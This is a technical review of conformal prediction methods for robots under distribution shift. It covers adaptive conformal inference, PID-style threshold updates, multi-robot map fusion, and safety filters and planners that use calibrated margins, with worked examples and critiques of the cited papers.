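|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 51.5% | 49.5% | 90.9% | 79.8% |
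| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 30.0% | 29.1% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 75.4% | 42.0% | 93.1% | 79.6% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 23.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% | 80.3% |

On CIFAR-100, plain pseudo-labels made coverage much worse. The sets contained about 0.8 classes on average at every noise level, as the theory predicts for an 80% target, so they didn't grow as the images became harder. Using random classes prevented this but often made the sets larger than necessary. On CIFAR-100, the sets averaged 15.2 classes, compared with 5.8 after recalibration with correct labels.

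### Confident errors in unlabelled data

Neither optimal transport nor pseudo-labels can detect that a network is confidently wrong. Suppose a classifier gives "wall" a probability of 0.99 for each of 500 foggy images from one city and 500 from another. All the images from the first city show walls, but 100 from the second show lorries. The network's outputs are the same for both cities, so any method that uses only those outputs will compute the same threshold.

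Suppose the network gives "wall" a probability of 0.99, and the score is one minus the probability of the true class. The true score is then 0.01 if the object is a wall and close to 1 if it is a lorry. The version of optimal transport that uses the lowest and highest scores allows for both cases but doesn't identify the right one. The version with sampled labels draws "wall" 99 times out of 100. The pseudo-label is also "wall", and the network's confidence is too high for a random class to replace it. Other images, on which the network is uncertain, may happen to raise the threshold enough to cover some of the lorries.

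These methods therefore help when fog makes the network less confident, which is probably what happened in the ImageNet-C tests. The MNIST result may be low because the network stayed confident about digits it got wrong.

### Combining maps from several robots

Other robots or sensors can supply information that one network's output doesn't contain. Mahajan, Raghavan and Johansson (2026), in *Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees*, combine occupancy maps from several robots equipped with laser scanners. Each robot's guarantee is weaker because the robot sees only part of the building and its successive scans depend on each other.

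For each location, the combined map returns "free", "occupied" or both. Each robot sends its neighbours an e-value for each label. An e-value is a number that is at most 1 on average if the label is right, so a high e-value is evidence against the label. The average of several e-values is still an e-value, no matter how the robots' errors depend on each other.

A robot that exchanges data with four others divides the error level by five, so at α = 0.1 each robot gets 0.02. If one robot rules out "free" with an e-value of 1/0.02 = 50 and the others have no evidence, the average of the five e-values is 10. A correct label has at most a 10% chance of reaching an average of 10, so the map can exclude "free" using evidence from the one robot that has seen the location. Where the evidence is weaker, the map returns both labels.

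Mahajan and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α for any communication network and any distribution of sensor noise. They assume that conditions stay nearly constant while each robot calibrates and that the dependence between scans fades over time. In simulation, coverage met its targets, but a significant part of the map remained undecided. This part shrank when more robots could communicate with each other.

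The guarantee is an average over locations, and only about 5% of them were occupied, so even a map that marked everything as free would meet a 90% target. To protect a robot from obstacles, the guarantee would have to hold for occupied locations separately.

### Who supplies the radius?

A robust set is only as trustworthy as the radius chosen for it. Aolaritei and colleagues set theirs by hand and leave automatic estimation to future work. To compare against the chi-squared method, they tuned that method's radius separately for each test, and note that coverage was very sensitive to the choice. Cauchois and colleagues propose estimating the radius from an assumed collection of possible shifts or by solving an optimisation problem. Aolaritei and colleagues consider both options restrictive and computationally demanding.

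Unlabelled deployment images don't reliably give a useful limit on how far the score distribution has shifted. They can show how far the image distribution has shifted, and if the correct answers for given images stay the same, the score distribution has shifted no further in total variation distance. But that limit is close to 1, the maximum possible distance, whenever the old and new images are easy to tell apart. If the correct answers can change, the images alone give no limit on the shift in scores.

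For classifiers, the lowest and highest class scores give a bound without labels. Correia and Louizos derive such a bound for a single value of α, but find it too loose to be useful unless the lowest and highest scores are close to the true ones. For a distance or a pose, the true score has no natural maximum, so the engineer also has to restrict the range of possible answers.

Labelled data from earlier sites can help set the radius if the new site is comparable to them. Suppose an engineer measures the distance between the score distribution at a fixed reference warehouse and the one at each of 19 other warehouses. If the next warehouse is exchangeable with the 19, the probability that its distance exceeds the largest of theirs is at most 1/20, ignoring measurement error. Using that largest distance as the radius at α = 0.1 limits the overall miss rate to 0.05 + 0.10 = 15%. This requires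 no labels from the new warehouse, but the prediction set is unbounded if any of the 19 distances is 0.1 or more.

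## Can the threshold be corrected while the robot runs?

The methods described so far fix the threshold before the robot starts, so someone has to know or guess the shift in advance. An online conformal method adjusts the threshold while the robot runs, based on which recent prediction sets missed the right answer. It needs no weights or radius, but the robot has to get feedback soon after each prediction on whether the set contained the right answer.

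### Adaptive conformal inference

Most of these methods build on adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. ACI replaces the fixed error level α with a working level α_t and uses the (1 − α_t)-quantile of the stored scores as the threshold. Once the true answer is known, err_t is 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise. The next working level is

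α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working level by 0.009, which enlarges the next set. Each success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when there is one miss for every nine successes.

When the working level α_t is below 0, ACI returns every possible answer, so it can't miss and the level rises. When α_t is above 1, ACI returns no answers, so it must miss and the level falls. No step is larger than γ, so α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

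Adding up the first T updates gives

α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses).

Rearranging, the number of misses differs from αT by exactly (α₁ − α_{T+1})/γ. Since α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any sequence of data, even if neighbouring video frames depend on each other, fog arrives, or the robot's own actions change what it sees.

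Suppose a robot makes ten predictions a second, with α = α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01. After 100 seconds, or 1,000 predictions, the bound is 0.91/10 = 0.091, which allows a miss rate of up to 19%. After about 17 minutes, this maximum falls to just under 11%.

The derivation gives a tighter limit on excess misses at the start of a run. The level can fall only from 0.1 to −0.01, which allows 11 misses more than the target, so the miss rate over the first 100 seconds is at most 11.1%. But fog may arrive later, when the level is high. A fall from 1.01 to −0.01 allows 102 extra misses, so the miss rate over a later 100 seconds could be about 20%.

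### What a long-run average permits

Suppose the robot drives through an empty corridor for 90 seconds and its software counts each empty frame as a success. The working level rises from 0.1 to 1.0, and the prediction sets then contain almost nothing. If a pedestrian now steps out, the robot could miss them in each of the next 100 frames, or ten seconds, before the level returns to 0.1. The miss rate over all 1,000 frames would still be exactly 10%. Updating only on frames that contain something to detect would avoid this failure.

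In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) look for clusters of misses by computing the miss rate in every window of 100 or 250 steps and reporting the largest deviation from the target. A robot team could do the same with its logs.

Average coverage can also be right when the prediction sets are useless. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a rule that outputs a set containing everything 90% of the time, and an empty set otherwise, also meets the long-run bound. ACI can come close to this. If fog makes every error larger than all the stored ones, no finite threshold taken from the store is large enough. With γ = 0.01, ACI then settles into a cycle of nine sets that contain everything and one that misses. The cycle ends only when errors measured in the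 fog enter the store.

Bhatnagar and colleagues exclude all-or-nothing rules with a second measure, regret. At a 90% target, a threshold's loss is 0.9 for every metre its margin is too small and 0.1 for every metre it is too large. Regret is the total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold, chosen with hindsight. If every error is 0.4 m and a full set extends to 5 m, the all-or-nothing rule has an average loss of about 0.45 per step, while a fixed margin of 0.4 m has none, so the rule's regret grows with every step. Low regret doesn't guarantee coverage, so a method needs separate proofs of the two.

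### How large should the steps be?

A small γ makes ACI slow to react, and a large one makes its sets unstable. If the working level starts at 0.1, it falls below 0 after 112 consecutive misses with γ = 0.001, 12 with γ = 0.01 and 2 with γ = 0.1. At ten predictions a second, a robot using γ = 0.001 could be wrong for 11 seconds before its sets included everything. With γ = 0.1, it would have to treat all space as occupied after two consecutive misses.

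Gibbs and Candès show that γ should be larger when conditions change faster, but an engineer rarely knows the speed of change in advance. They used γ = 0.005 to predict the volatility of 12 stocks, and display results for four that they picked because a fixed α clearly failed on them. On those four, ACI's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range that chance alone would produce.

Later methods reduce the dependence on one step size. The follow-up *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) runs several copies with different step sizes and combines them. Bhatnagar and colleagues' method starts a new copy at every step and gives each a limited lifetime. Each copy begins with the latest combined threshold and then learns only from errors made during its lifetime. The method achieves low regret over time intervals of every length, which suits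 a robot that passes through several environments in a day.

Steps of constant size also move the coverage at any given moment away from 90%, even when the data distribution has not changed. A perfectly calibrated robot with independent errors makes about 1,000 misses in 10,000 predictions, with a standard deviation of 30. In the example above, ACI allows at most 1,011. It can keep the count this steady only by enlarging sets when chance has produced too many misses and shrinking them when it has produced too few.

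*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that a method can keep the miss rate within a permitted deviation from its target on every data sequence and still match split conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, on independent data. This is possible if the permitted deviation shrinks no faster than 1/√T over T steps. The paper's method uses the ordinary split conformal threshold and overrides it only when the miss count gets close to its limit. A stricter requirement, such as ACI's 1/T, unavoidably makes coverage at individual moments less accurate.

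Shrinking the steps over time also reduces the fluctuations, and *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves a long-run bound for this method. But a robot may need large steps late in a run. If the steps shrink in proportion to t^(−0.6) and the robot makes ten predictions a second, the steps after an hour are about 540 times smaller than the first, so the robot would adapt very slowly to fog that arrived then.

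### Conformal PID control

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) adjusts the threshold directly rather than the working level. The method is based on the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, which engineers use to hold a quantity such as temperature at a set value.

The proportional part is q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α). With a step η of 0.05 m, the pallet robot's margin widens by 4.5 cm after a miss and narrows by 0.5 cm after a success. If no error ever exceeds 2 m, the number of misses differs from its target by at most (2 + 0.05)/0.05 = 41. The margin stays finite, unlike ACI's. In a test on Amazon's share price, both methods kept coverage close to 90% with large steps, but ACI often did this by returning infinite sets.

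The integral part adds a correction based on the total number of excess misses so far. The correction is small at first but becomes infinite when the total reaches a limit that grows more slowly than T. This guarantees the long-run average even if prediction errors have no maximum, but it allows infinite sets again as a last resort. Because the total includes all past misses, the average can look right late in a long run while recent coverage is poor. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw such swings in coverage with Google's share price and suggest counting only recent misses.

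The third part is a second model that forecasts the next score. For four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, this model used errors from other states. Over one ten-week stretch, the original forecast range contained the true count in 2 weeks, while the range from the version with all three parts contained it in 7. The target was 80%. When the scores have no predictable pattern, the second model only adds noise and can make coverage less stable.

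### Where the record of misses comes from

All these updates need err_t. For a forecast of where a pedestrian will be in one second, the robot can compare the forecast with the person's observed position a second later. It usually has no such check for a missed obstacle. If the detector overlooks a chair, there is no box to compare, and the detector will probably overlook the chair in the next frame too. If the software logs this as a success, the update makes the next sets smaller. The long-run bound still holds, but only for logged misses. If the robot detects only half of its misses, a logged rate of 10% means a true rate of 20%.

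Delayed feedback weakens the bound, even if it always arrives. El Halabi and Brandt study a form of ACI for forecasts made τ steps ahead, which splits the updates into τ interleaved sequences, each updated once every τ steps. If all sequences start at the same level, the bound becomes τ times as large. For a robot that makes ten forecasts a second, each one second ahead, τ is 10. After 100 seconds the bound still allows any miss rate, and the robot must run for about two and a half hours before the permitted rate falls to 11%.

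Delay matters less if conditions change slowly. El Halabi and Brandt compare the feedback delay τ with L, the time over which the correlation between errors fades. With a delay of 10 steps, about 90% of the correlation remains when the feedback arrives if L is 100 steps, but only 14% if L is 5. In their simulations, the ratio τ/L explained performance well when the errors were correlated, but less well when only their spread changed or when conditions jumped between regimes.

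**Occasional labels.** A robot may get labels for only some frames, for instance when a person checks them. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the proportional update to this case for robots that learn from a human expert. A common version, which *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) sets out, divides the step by the probability of getting a label. If the pallet robot gets labels for a random 10% of frames, each observed miss widens the margin by 45 cm instead of 4.5 cm. Coverage is right on average, but the margin changes in large jumps. The correction also fails if missed obstacles never get labeled.

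*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the robot never learns whether a set it used contained the correct label. At each step, the system randomly chooses either to return a set or to ask for the correct label. With six candidate thresholds and 10,000 steps, it asks about 464 times, and expected coverage is at most 17 percentage points below the chosen level β. With a million steps, it asks 10,000 times and the shortfall is at most 3.7 points. The tests used image and text classifiers. The proof assumes that the data sequence is fixed in advance, which is not true of a robot whose actions determine what it sees next.

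A robot can also check its camera against a proxy for the true labels, such as a laser scan or a closer view of the same place a few seconds later. The bound then applies to the miss rate measured with the proxy. If the proxy is wrong about whether a miss occurred in at most 3% of steps, the true miss rate is within three percentage points of the measured one. But measuring the proxy's error rate requires real labels, and that rate may rise in the conditions that caused the shift, such as fog, which degrades laser scans as well as camera images.

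### Slowing down when the threshold rises

A rising threshold also indicates that predictions are getting worse. In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used it to change a robot's behaviour. On a simulated four-lane highway with 50 other cars, they trained one driving policy to avoid collisions and another to both avoid collisions and drive fast. A network predicted how close the nearest car would be three steps later, and the proportional update adjusted a threshold intended to cover 90% of the network's errors. The car switched to the cautious policy when the prediction plus the threshold exceeded a fixed limit.

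Huang and colleagues trained everything at speeds of 20 to 30 m/s and then raised the top speed. They also trained a policy that received the threshold as an input and had to learn how to use it. Each run ended after 40 seconds or at a collision, and the table gives averages over 500 runs.

| Top speed allowed | Fast policy | Learned use of the threshold | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 32.2 s at 29.4 m/s | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s |
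| 40 m/s | 19.4 s at 35.1 m/s | 25.0 s at 32.1 m/s | 37.8 s at 23.9 m/s |
| 50 m/s | 13.3 s at 36.0 m/s | 20.1 s at 34.0 m/s | 34.9 s at 25.3 m/s |

The switching car lasted longest, but it also drove much more slowly, and slow driving is safer with or without conformal prediction. A fairer comparison varies the switching limit and measures speed at equal collision frequency. In that comparison, the conformal switch drove faster than switches based on other uncertainty estimates or on the prediction alone. Huang and colleagues think the learned policy did worse because high thresholds were rare in its training.

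A later experiment used a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with a tracking camera mounted on it. A network predicted whether the camera's localization software would soon report a failure, and the robot slowed down when the sum of this prediction and an 80% threshold was high. The robot walked a triangle, a rectangle and a hexagon three times each, within the speed range used in training and again beyond it. It generally ended closer to its starting point, and took slightly longer, than when it followed a rule that ignored the threshold.

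Coverage on the hexagon averaged above 80%, but the feedback was a proxy that missed errors when the software lost its position without reporting a failure. Huang and colleagues also added a rule to counter false alarms: the robot speeds up if the prediction minus the threshold is below 0.2 and their sum is above 1.1. Both conditions can hold only when the threshold is above 0.45, so the robot sometimes accelerates when its uncertainty is large.

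### Updating margins in a crowd

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of updating the margins around pedestrians. The robot forecasts each person's position up to 12 steps ahead and keeps a separate threshold for each step. When the forecast time arrives, the robot combines everyone's errors into one score, the square root of the sum of their squares, and compares it with the threshold it stored when it made the forecast. If nine people are each 0.2 m from their forecast positions, the score is 0.6 m, and the robot applies a margin of that size to every person. The margins therefore tend to grow with the number of people.

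The table shows the results under distribution shift, with eight simulated pedestrians walking in random directions in the navigation test. The gap is the average difference between the actual score and the threshold.

| Update | Gap, 6 steps ahead | Gap, 12 steps ahead | Reached the goal | Collided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI | 0.183 | 0.386 | 20% | 10% | 58.6 s |
| Proportional | 0.205 | 0.543 | 100% | 20% | 29.5 s |
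| Proportional and integral | 0.225 | 0.463 | 100% | 20% | 28.8 s |

ACI's gaps look small only because they exclude the frames in which its threshold was infinite. In those frames the planner often found no permitted path, which explains the low success rate. The case for adding the integral part is much weaker, because it reduced the gap at 12 steps but increased it at 6, and the difference in travel time is smaller than the variation between runs.

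The complete system, which uses the proportional and integral update, collided in 2 of 90 runs across nine crowd settings. But each setting had only ten runs, and a robot that collides in a quarter of its runs still has about a 6% chance of completing ten without a collision. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot but give no success or collision rates for those runs.

Their bound on the share of steps in which the robot comes too close to someone has four parts: the target miss rate, a term for the finite length of the run, the share of steps in which the robot found no action it could certify as safe, and the share in which the tracker had lost or never found a relevant pedestrian. The second term shrinks roughly as 1/log T for a run of T steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. The threshold update can't reduce the last term, which is the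 missed-obstacle problem again, because a person without a track produces no forecast error to learn from.

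## What do planners and safety filters gain from prediction sets?

A margin around a pedestrian makes a robot safer only if it changes what the robot does. A planner can use the margin to choose a route, and a safety filter can use it to check the next command. A guarantee about errors may then lead to a guarantee about collisions, but only if the robot and its surroundings meet further conditions.

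### From a margin to a constraint

Suppose a robot and a pedestrian each have a radius of 0.3 m, so their centres must stay at least 0.6 m apart. The robot predicts where the pedestrian will be in one second, and calibration gives this prediction a margin of q = 0.5 m. The planner keeps the robot at least 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 m from the predicted position. If the prediction is off by at most 0.5 m, the centres will be at least 0.6 m apart.

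The same step works for other constraints. Let c(x, y) be zero or positive when a robot in state x is safe from an obstacle at y. Suppose c has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L for each metre the obstacle moves. If the planner requires c(x, ŷ) ≥ L·q at the predicted position ŷ, and the true position y lies within q of ŷ, then

c(x, y) ≥ c(x, ŷ) − L·q ≥ 0.

For a minimum distance, L is 1, so the planner enlarges every obstacle by q. This can waste space, and *SCORE* (2026) points out that convex regions cover free space around nonconvex obstacles. When the robot has a limited number of possible states, the constraint can be a list of permitted actions. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) restricts a taxiing airplane's actions this way, using a prediction set of the states it might be in.

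### Barrier functions

A safety filter takes the command that another controller proposes and changes it as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In every safe state, the robot must have at least one command that keeps

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. For a robot driving towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall minus 0.5 m. With γ = 1 per second, the robot may approach at 1 m/s when h is 1 m, but only at 0.2 m/s when h is 0.2 m.

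The robot has only an estimate of its state. If h has Lipschitz constant L and the estimate is off by at most q, then h(true state) ≥ h(estimate) − L·q. So h(estimate) ≥ L·q implies h(true state) ≥ 0. With L = 1 and q = 0.3 m, a robot that estimates h as 1 m must act as if h were 0.7 m and approach at no more than 0.7 m/s. The true value of h allows at least that speed, so the true distance also stays safe.

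In the wall example, the command alone determines how fast h changes. For most robots, the rate also depends on the true state, such as the robot's heading, so the filter has to allow for errors in both h and its rate of change.

### From one moment to a whole run

A run fails if there is a collision at any step, so an error level of 0.1 per step is of little use over 100 steps. The Bonferroni lower bound on the probability of a run without misses is 1 − 100 × 0.1 = −9, which guarantees nothing. If misses were independent, only about one run in 38,000 would have none.

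An engineer can keep the error level for a whole run at 0.1 by splitting it evenly across 100 steps, which gives α = 0.001 per step. A finite threshold then requires at least 999 calibration runs. With exactly 999, each step's margin is the largest error observed at that step in those runs.

A better approach is to score each calibration run as a whole, as Feliren and colleagues did with navigation routes. Here the score is the worst normalised error:

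S = maxₜ eₜ/σₜ.

Here eₜ is the error at step t, and σₜ is a typical or maximum error at that step, measured on separate data. Suppose σₜ is 0.2 m for predictions one second ahead and 0.8 m for those four seconds ahead. A run with errors of 0.15 m and 0.40 m has normalised errors of 0.75 and 0.50, so its score is the larger value, 0.75. If the calibrated threshold is 1.25, the margins are 0.25 m and 1.00 m. Without normalisation, the large errors at four seconds would make the margin at one second just as wide as the margin at four.

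The error level for the whole run then stays at 0.1. Nine calibration runs are enough to give a finite threshold, but the margins will be wide with so few.

### Planning among pedestrians

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) adds calibrated margins to a model predictive controller. At each step, such a controller computes a sequence of commands for the next few seconds, carries out the first one and then plans again. Because the robot replans before it reaches the later positions, the safety proof requires only the one-step margins to hold throughout the run. The margins for later steps help the planner avoid routes that will soon be blocked.

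Lindemann and colleagues split the error level evenly across the steps. In a simulation with three pedestrians, they used 2,000 calibration runs, 20 steps and a 95% target. The margins computed at the start covered the pedestrians' whole paths in 498 of 500 test runs (99.6%), so the even split was conservative.

A second test, in the driving simulator CARLA, had a car cross a junction with four pedestrians. The car broke the distance constraint in one of 100 runs, which Lindemann and colleagues take as confirmation of their theorem. But they changed the method in three ways that weaken the guarantee:

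- Each run had 60 steps, but they split the error level over only 30 because they had few calibration runs. By the Bonferroni argument, this guarantees 90% for the whole run, not 95%.
- For each prediction distance, they used the smallest of the margins calibrated at different times.
- They let the planner violate the constraint at a cost, because the simple model of the car didn't match the simulator and the planner would otherwise have failed to find a plan.

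The result shows that the planner worked well at this junction, but it doesn't test the theorem.

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022), Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues used an online conformal method to plan a robot's motion around moving agents. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds on their predictor to block unsafe actions while the robot plans. As with other online methods, the guarantee holds only on average over time.

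### Generating calibration data for the traffic at hand

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, aim for a guarantee that covers the whole run even when traffic differs from the original calibration data. They assume the robot can observe a number that describes the traffic, such as its density or how much other road users move sideways. Their method has four steps.

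1. Before deployment, train a diffusion model, a network that generates random samples, to produce prediction errors typical of each traffic condition.
2. Measure the current condition for a short time.
3. Generate errors for that condition, compute the worst normalised error for each simulated run, and set the threshold from these scores.
4. Add a robust margin, because the generated errors may differ from the real ones.

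The test used a simulated two-lane corridor, where a vehicle had to avoid two others. In the original data, the other two kept to their lanes. Across ten shifted environments, they drifted progressively further, from near the centre line to well across it. The diffusion model was trained on only five of these environments. The target was 90%.

| Variant | Source of the scores | Robust margin | Open-loop result |
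|---|---|---|---|
| Case 0 | One original condition | None | Frequent safety violations |
| Case 1 | Generated for the observed condition | None | Some safety violations |
| Case 2 | Generated for the observed condition | From data in the test conditions | Almost always safe |
| Case 3 | Generated for the observed condition | From a theoretical bound on the model's error | Almost always safe |

In the open-loop test, the vehicle planned only once, at the start. In the closed-loop test, it replanned at every step, which reduced collisions even where coverage was poor. Only Cases 2 and 3 reached the coverage target in all ten environments. Replanning can therefore hide invalid margins, so a low collision rate alone is weak evidence that a prediction set is valid.

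The robust margins also have weaknesses. Case 2 needs recorded errors from the new condition, which an engineer may not have. For a condition without data, Rahaman and colleagues pool data from the most similar known conditions, which assumes that errors change smoothly between conditions. The theoretical bound in Case 3 limits a root-mean-square distance between real and generated errors, but the margin is meant to cover the largest change in any score, and a few runs can change a lot even when the average change is small.

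With 500 to 1,000 generated scores, planning took less than 0.5 s per step. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but their simulation used time steps of 0.125 s. A vehicle that took close to 0.5 s to plan would not finish before the next step was due.

### Noisy sensors in a safety filter

The planners above take the robot's position and the current positions of pedestrians as known. In *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) calibrate the robot's estimate of its own state. At each point on a grid of states, they collect noisy sensor readings and compute a threshold for the network's error. They use the largest threshold on the grid and add an allowance for states between the points.

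The resulting bound holds at every state, so it doesn't depend on the route the controller chooses. This is possible because a simulator can repeat the same state as often as necessary. The barrier condition also allows for error in the rate at which h changes and for the robot's movement between updates.

In a simulation, a small car with a laser scanner drove in a hallway 1.5 m wide. At α = 0.25, the error bound was 0.34 m. The car avoided the walls in 93 of 100 runs when the safety filter used this bound, compared with 16 when the filter treated the estimate as exact.

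The guarantee for a run is much weaker than this result. Yang and colleagues prove that a run with m updates is safe with probability at least (1 − α)ᵐ, which is about 6% for ten updates at α = 0.25. The proof multiplies the probabilities of successive updates, which requires fresh sensor noise at each update.

The car's safety filter allowed a total deviation of 0.35 m, which left only 0.01 m for movement between updates. At the car's top speed of about 1.4 m/s, the filter had to update roughly every 7 ms, or more than 4,000 times in a 30-second run. A 90% guarantee for that many updates would need about 40,000 calibration readings at each grid point, but the whole calibration set had only 12,500. Allowing a larger deviation would reduce the number of updates but leave the car less room in the hallway.

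The allowance between grid points depends on how quickly the sensor reading can change as the car moves. Yang and colleagues estimated this rate from samples, which can miss the fastest changes. Near a corner, a tiny movement of the car can shift a laser beam from a near wall to a far one, and no finite Lipschitz constant bounds the resulting jump in the reading.

### Keeping another robot in view

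In *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, Suganda and Hu (2026) studied a robot that uses a camera to follow another robot. The follower must stay between 0.3 m and 3 m from the leader and keep it in view. Its estimates are worst when the leader is near the edge of the image, where an error is also most likely to cause a failure.

They therefore divided the states into three risk groups by the value of h. For each of 450 calibration runs, the score in a group was the largest error while the follower was in that group. The error levels were 0.01 near the safety limits, 0.10 in the middle group and 0.45 well inside the limits. These are the results of 100 simulated runs with each method:

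| Margin in the safety filter | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| One margin, from low-risk states | 23% |
| One margin, from high-risk states | 73% |
| Separate margins for the three groups | 95% |

The large margin from high-risk states often left the filter without any permitted command. Smaller margins well inside the limits avoided this problem.

If a run visits all three groups, the theorem guarantees only a 1 − (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.45) = 44% probability of safety. Suganda and Hu explain the gap between 44% and 95% by noting that most errors well inside the limits do no harm. That is plausible, but the 95% is then a result for one simulated track, which the theorem does not guarantee.

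The theorem also assumes that the same controller produces the calibration and test runs. New margins change how the follower moves, which can cause closed-loop shift. The proof also assumes that the filter always keeps h(estimate) above the margin. But an estimate can jump between two camera frames even if the robots hardly move, and no command can prevent that. Yang and colleagues' correction to the rate of change would be one way to handle these jumps.

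### A person beside a robot arm

Unlike a car, a robot arm can usually stop within a fraction of a second. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, use this to protect a person working next to the arm. Cameras track 13 of the person's joints, and a network predicts their positions for the next ten frames, or 0.4 s. The prediction set for each joint and frame is a sphere, calibrated at α = 0.0001.

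Before each movement of a robot arm, a system called SARA shield checks the planned step and the braking that would then bring the arm to a full stop. If the arm could touch any region a person might occupy, the shield rejects the new movement, and the arm continues with the last one that passed the check, which ends in a stop.

Each prediction has 130 spheres, so the Bonferroni bound allows a miss in up to 1.3% of predictions. At least one sphere missed its joint in 1.3% of the test predictions. Such a miss is dangerous only if the arm is close enough to hit the person, so Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm. Four led to a dangerous contact. From this they calculate, with 99.999% confidence, that dangerous failures occur at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. The relevant industrial safety level requires fewer than 10⁻⁶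 per hour, as well as other measures such as protection against hardware faults.

This figure comes from failures counted in a test set, so it doesn't rely on the conformal theorem. But it depends on the simulated workplace, where the person was in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. If the risk is proportional to that time, someone in the path for the whole hour would face about 26 times the rate, well above the limit.

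The coverage results also suggest that the calibration data were too narrow. Individual spheres missed 0.016% of joints against a target of 0.01%. When Thumm and colleagues calibrated a single threshold for all 130 spheres, 0.046% of predictions had a miss, almost five times the target. The calibration data came from half of one person's recordings and the test data from another person. Thousands of overlapping clips of one person give little information about how much people differ.

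Despite these misses, the single threshold gave a smaller bound on the rate of dangerous failures, 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, because its spheres were larger. The median volume of the predicted regions rose from 0.09 to 0.41 m³, still less than the 0.69 m³ from the standard assumption that a person can move at 2 m/s in any direction.

Thumm and colleagues assume that exactly one person is present. Their system detects unusual camera images and replaces them with earlier predictions, and they note that the calibration doesn't cover these replacements. In their trials, a real robot arm always stopped before the operator could reach it, but they don't say how many trials they ran.

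### Requirements that extend over time

Some requirements concern more than the distance to an obstacle. A robot arm may have to show a box to an inspector, put it down at a target and move slowly whenever it is near the inspector. Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses such requirements as formulas with operators like "always" and "eventually". Each run gets a robustness value, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and increases with the margin.

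*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses this value to warn of failures during a run. The monitor predicts the rest of the run and computes the run's robustness from that prediction. The nonconformity score is the predicted robustness minus the true robustness. Subtracting the calibrated threshold from a new predicted robustness therefore gives a lower bound on the true robustness, and if this bound is positive, the monitor certifies the run at the chosen error level. A second version bounds the largest normalised error over all the predicted steps and also shows which part of the requirement is at risk.

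One test of the monitor used a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 60 feet. The deployment data had more noise, with a standard deviation of 3.5 feet instead of 3, and the estimated total variation distance between the score distributions was 0.142. With α = 0.2, the ordinary lower bound held in fewer than the target 80% of runs, while the robust bound reached the target.

As with other robust sets, the bound is finite only if the total variation distance is below α. Splitting α = 0.2 evenly over the five predicted steps would have lowered this limit to 0.2/5 = 0.04, and the monitor could not have certified anything. Scoring the whole run therefore needs less calibration data and tolerates larger shifts.

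*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) uses a similar check to choose a simulated F-16's throttle. In the hardest of four scenarios, the airspeed had to stay within 2% of its target for the last five seconds, despite sensor noise, delays and an inaccurate aircraft model. The learned controller alone succeeded in 60% of 20 runs. A simple limit on throttle changes raised this to 75%, and the conformal shield raised it to 95%.

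Beirami and Islam see this as evidence of a strong guarantee under distribution shift, but their calibration guarantees little over a run in other conditions, because it used one-step predictions in normal conditions at α = 0.30. When no throttle setting passes the check, their shield selects the one closest to meeting the requirement, so part of the gain may come from this extra search. Running the same shield with a margin of zero would show how much the conformal margin contributes.

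### When the planner finds no plan

All these guarantees require the planner or filter to find a permitted action at every step. Suppose the pedestrian who needs a distance of 1.1 m is walking down the middle of a corridor 2 m wide. The robot has a radius of 0.3 m, so its centre can be at most 0.7 m from the middle, which leaves no permitted route past the pedestrian. The robot could pass only if the calibrated margin were at most 0.1 m instead of 0.5 m.

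The robot can wait or reverse while the pedestrian is far away. If the pedestrian approaches faster than the robot can retreat, every command eventually breaks the constraint, and the theorem no longer applies.

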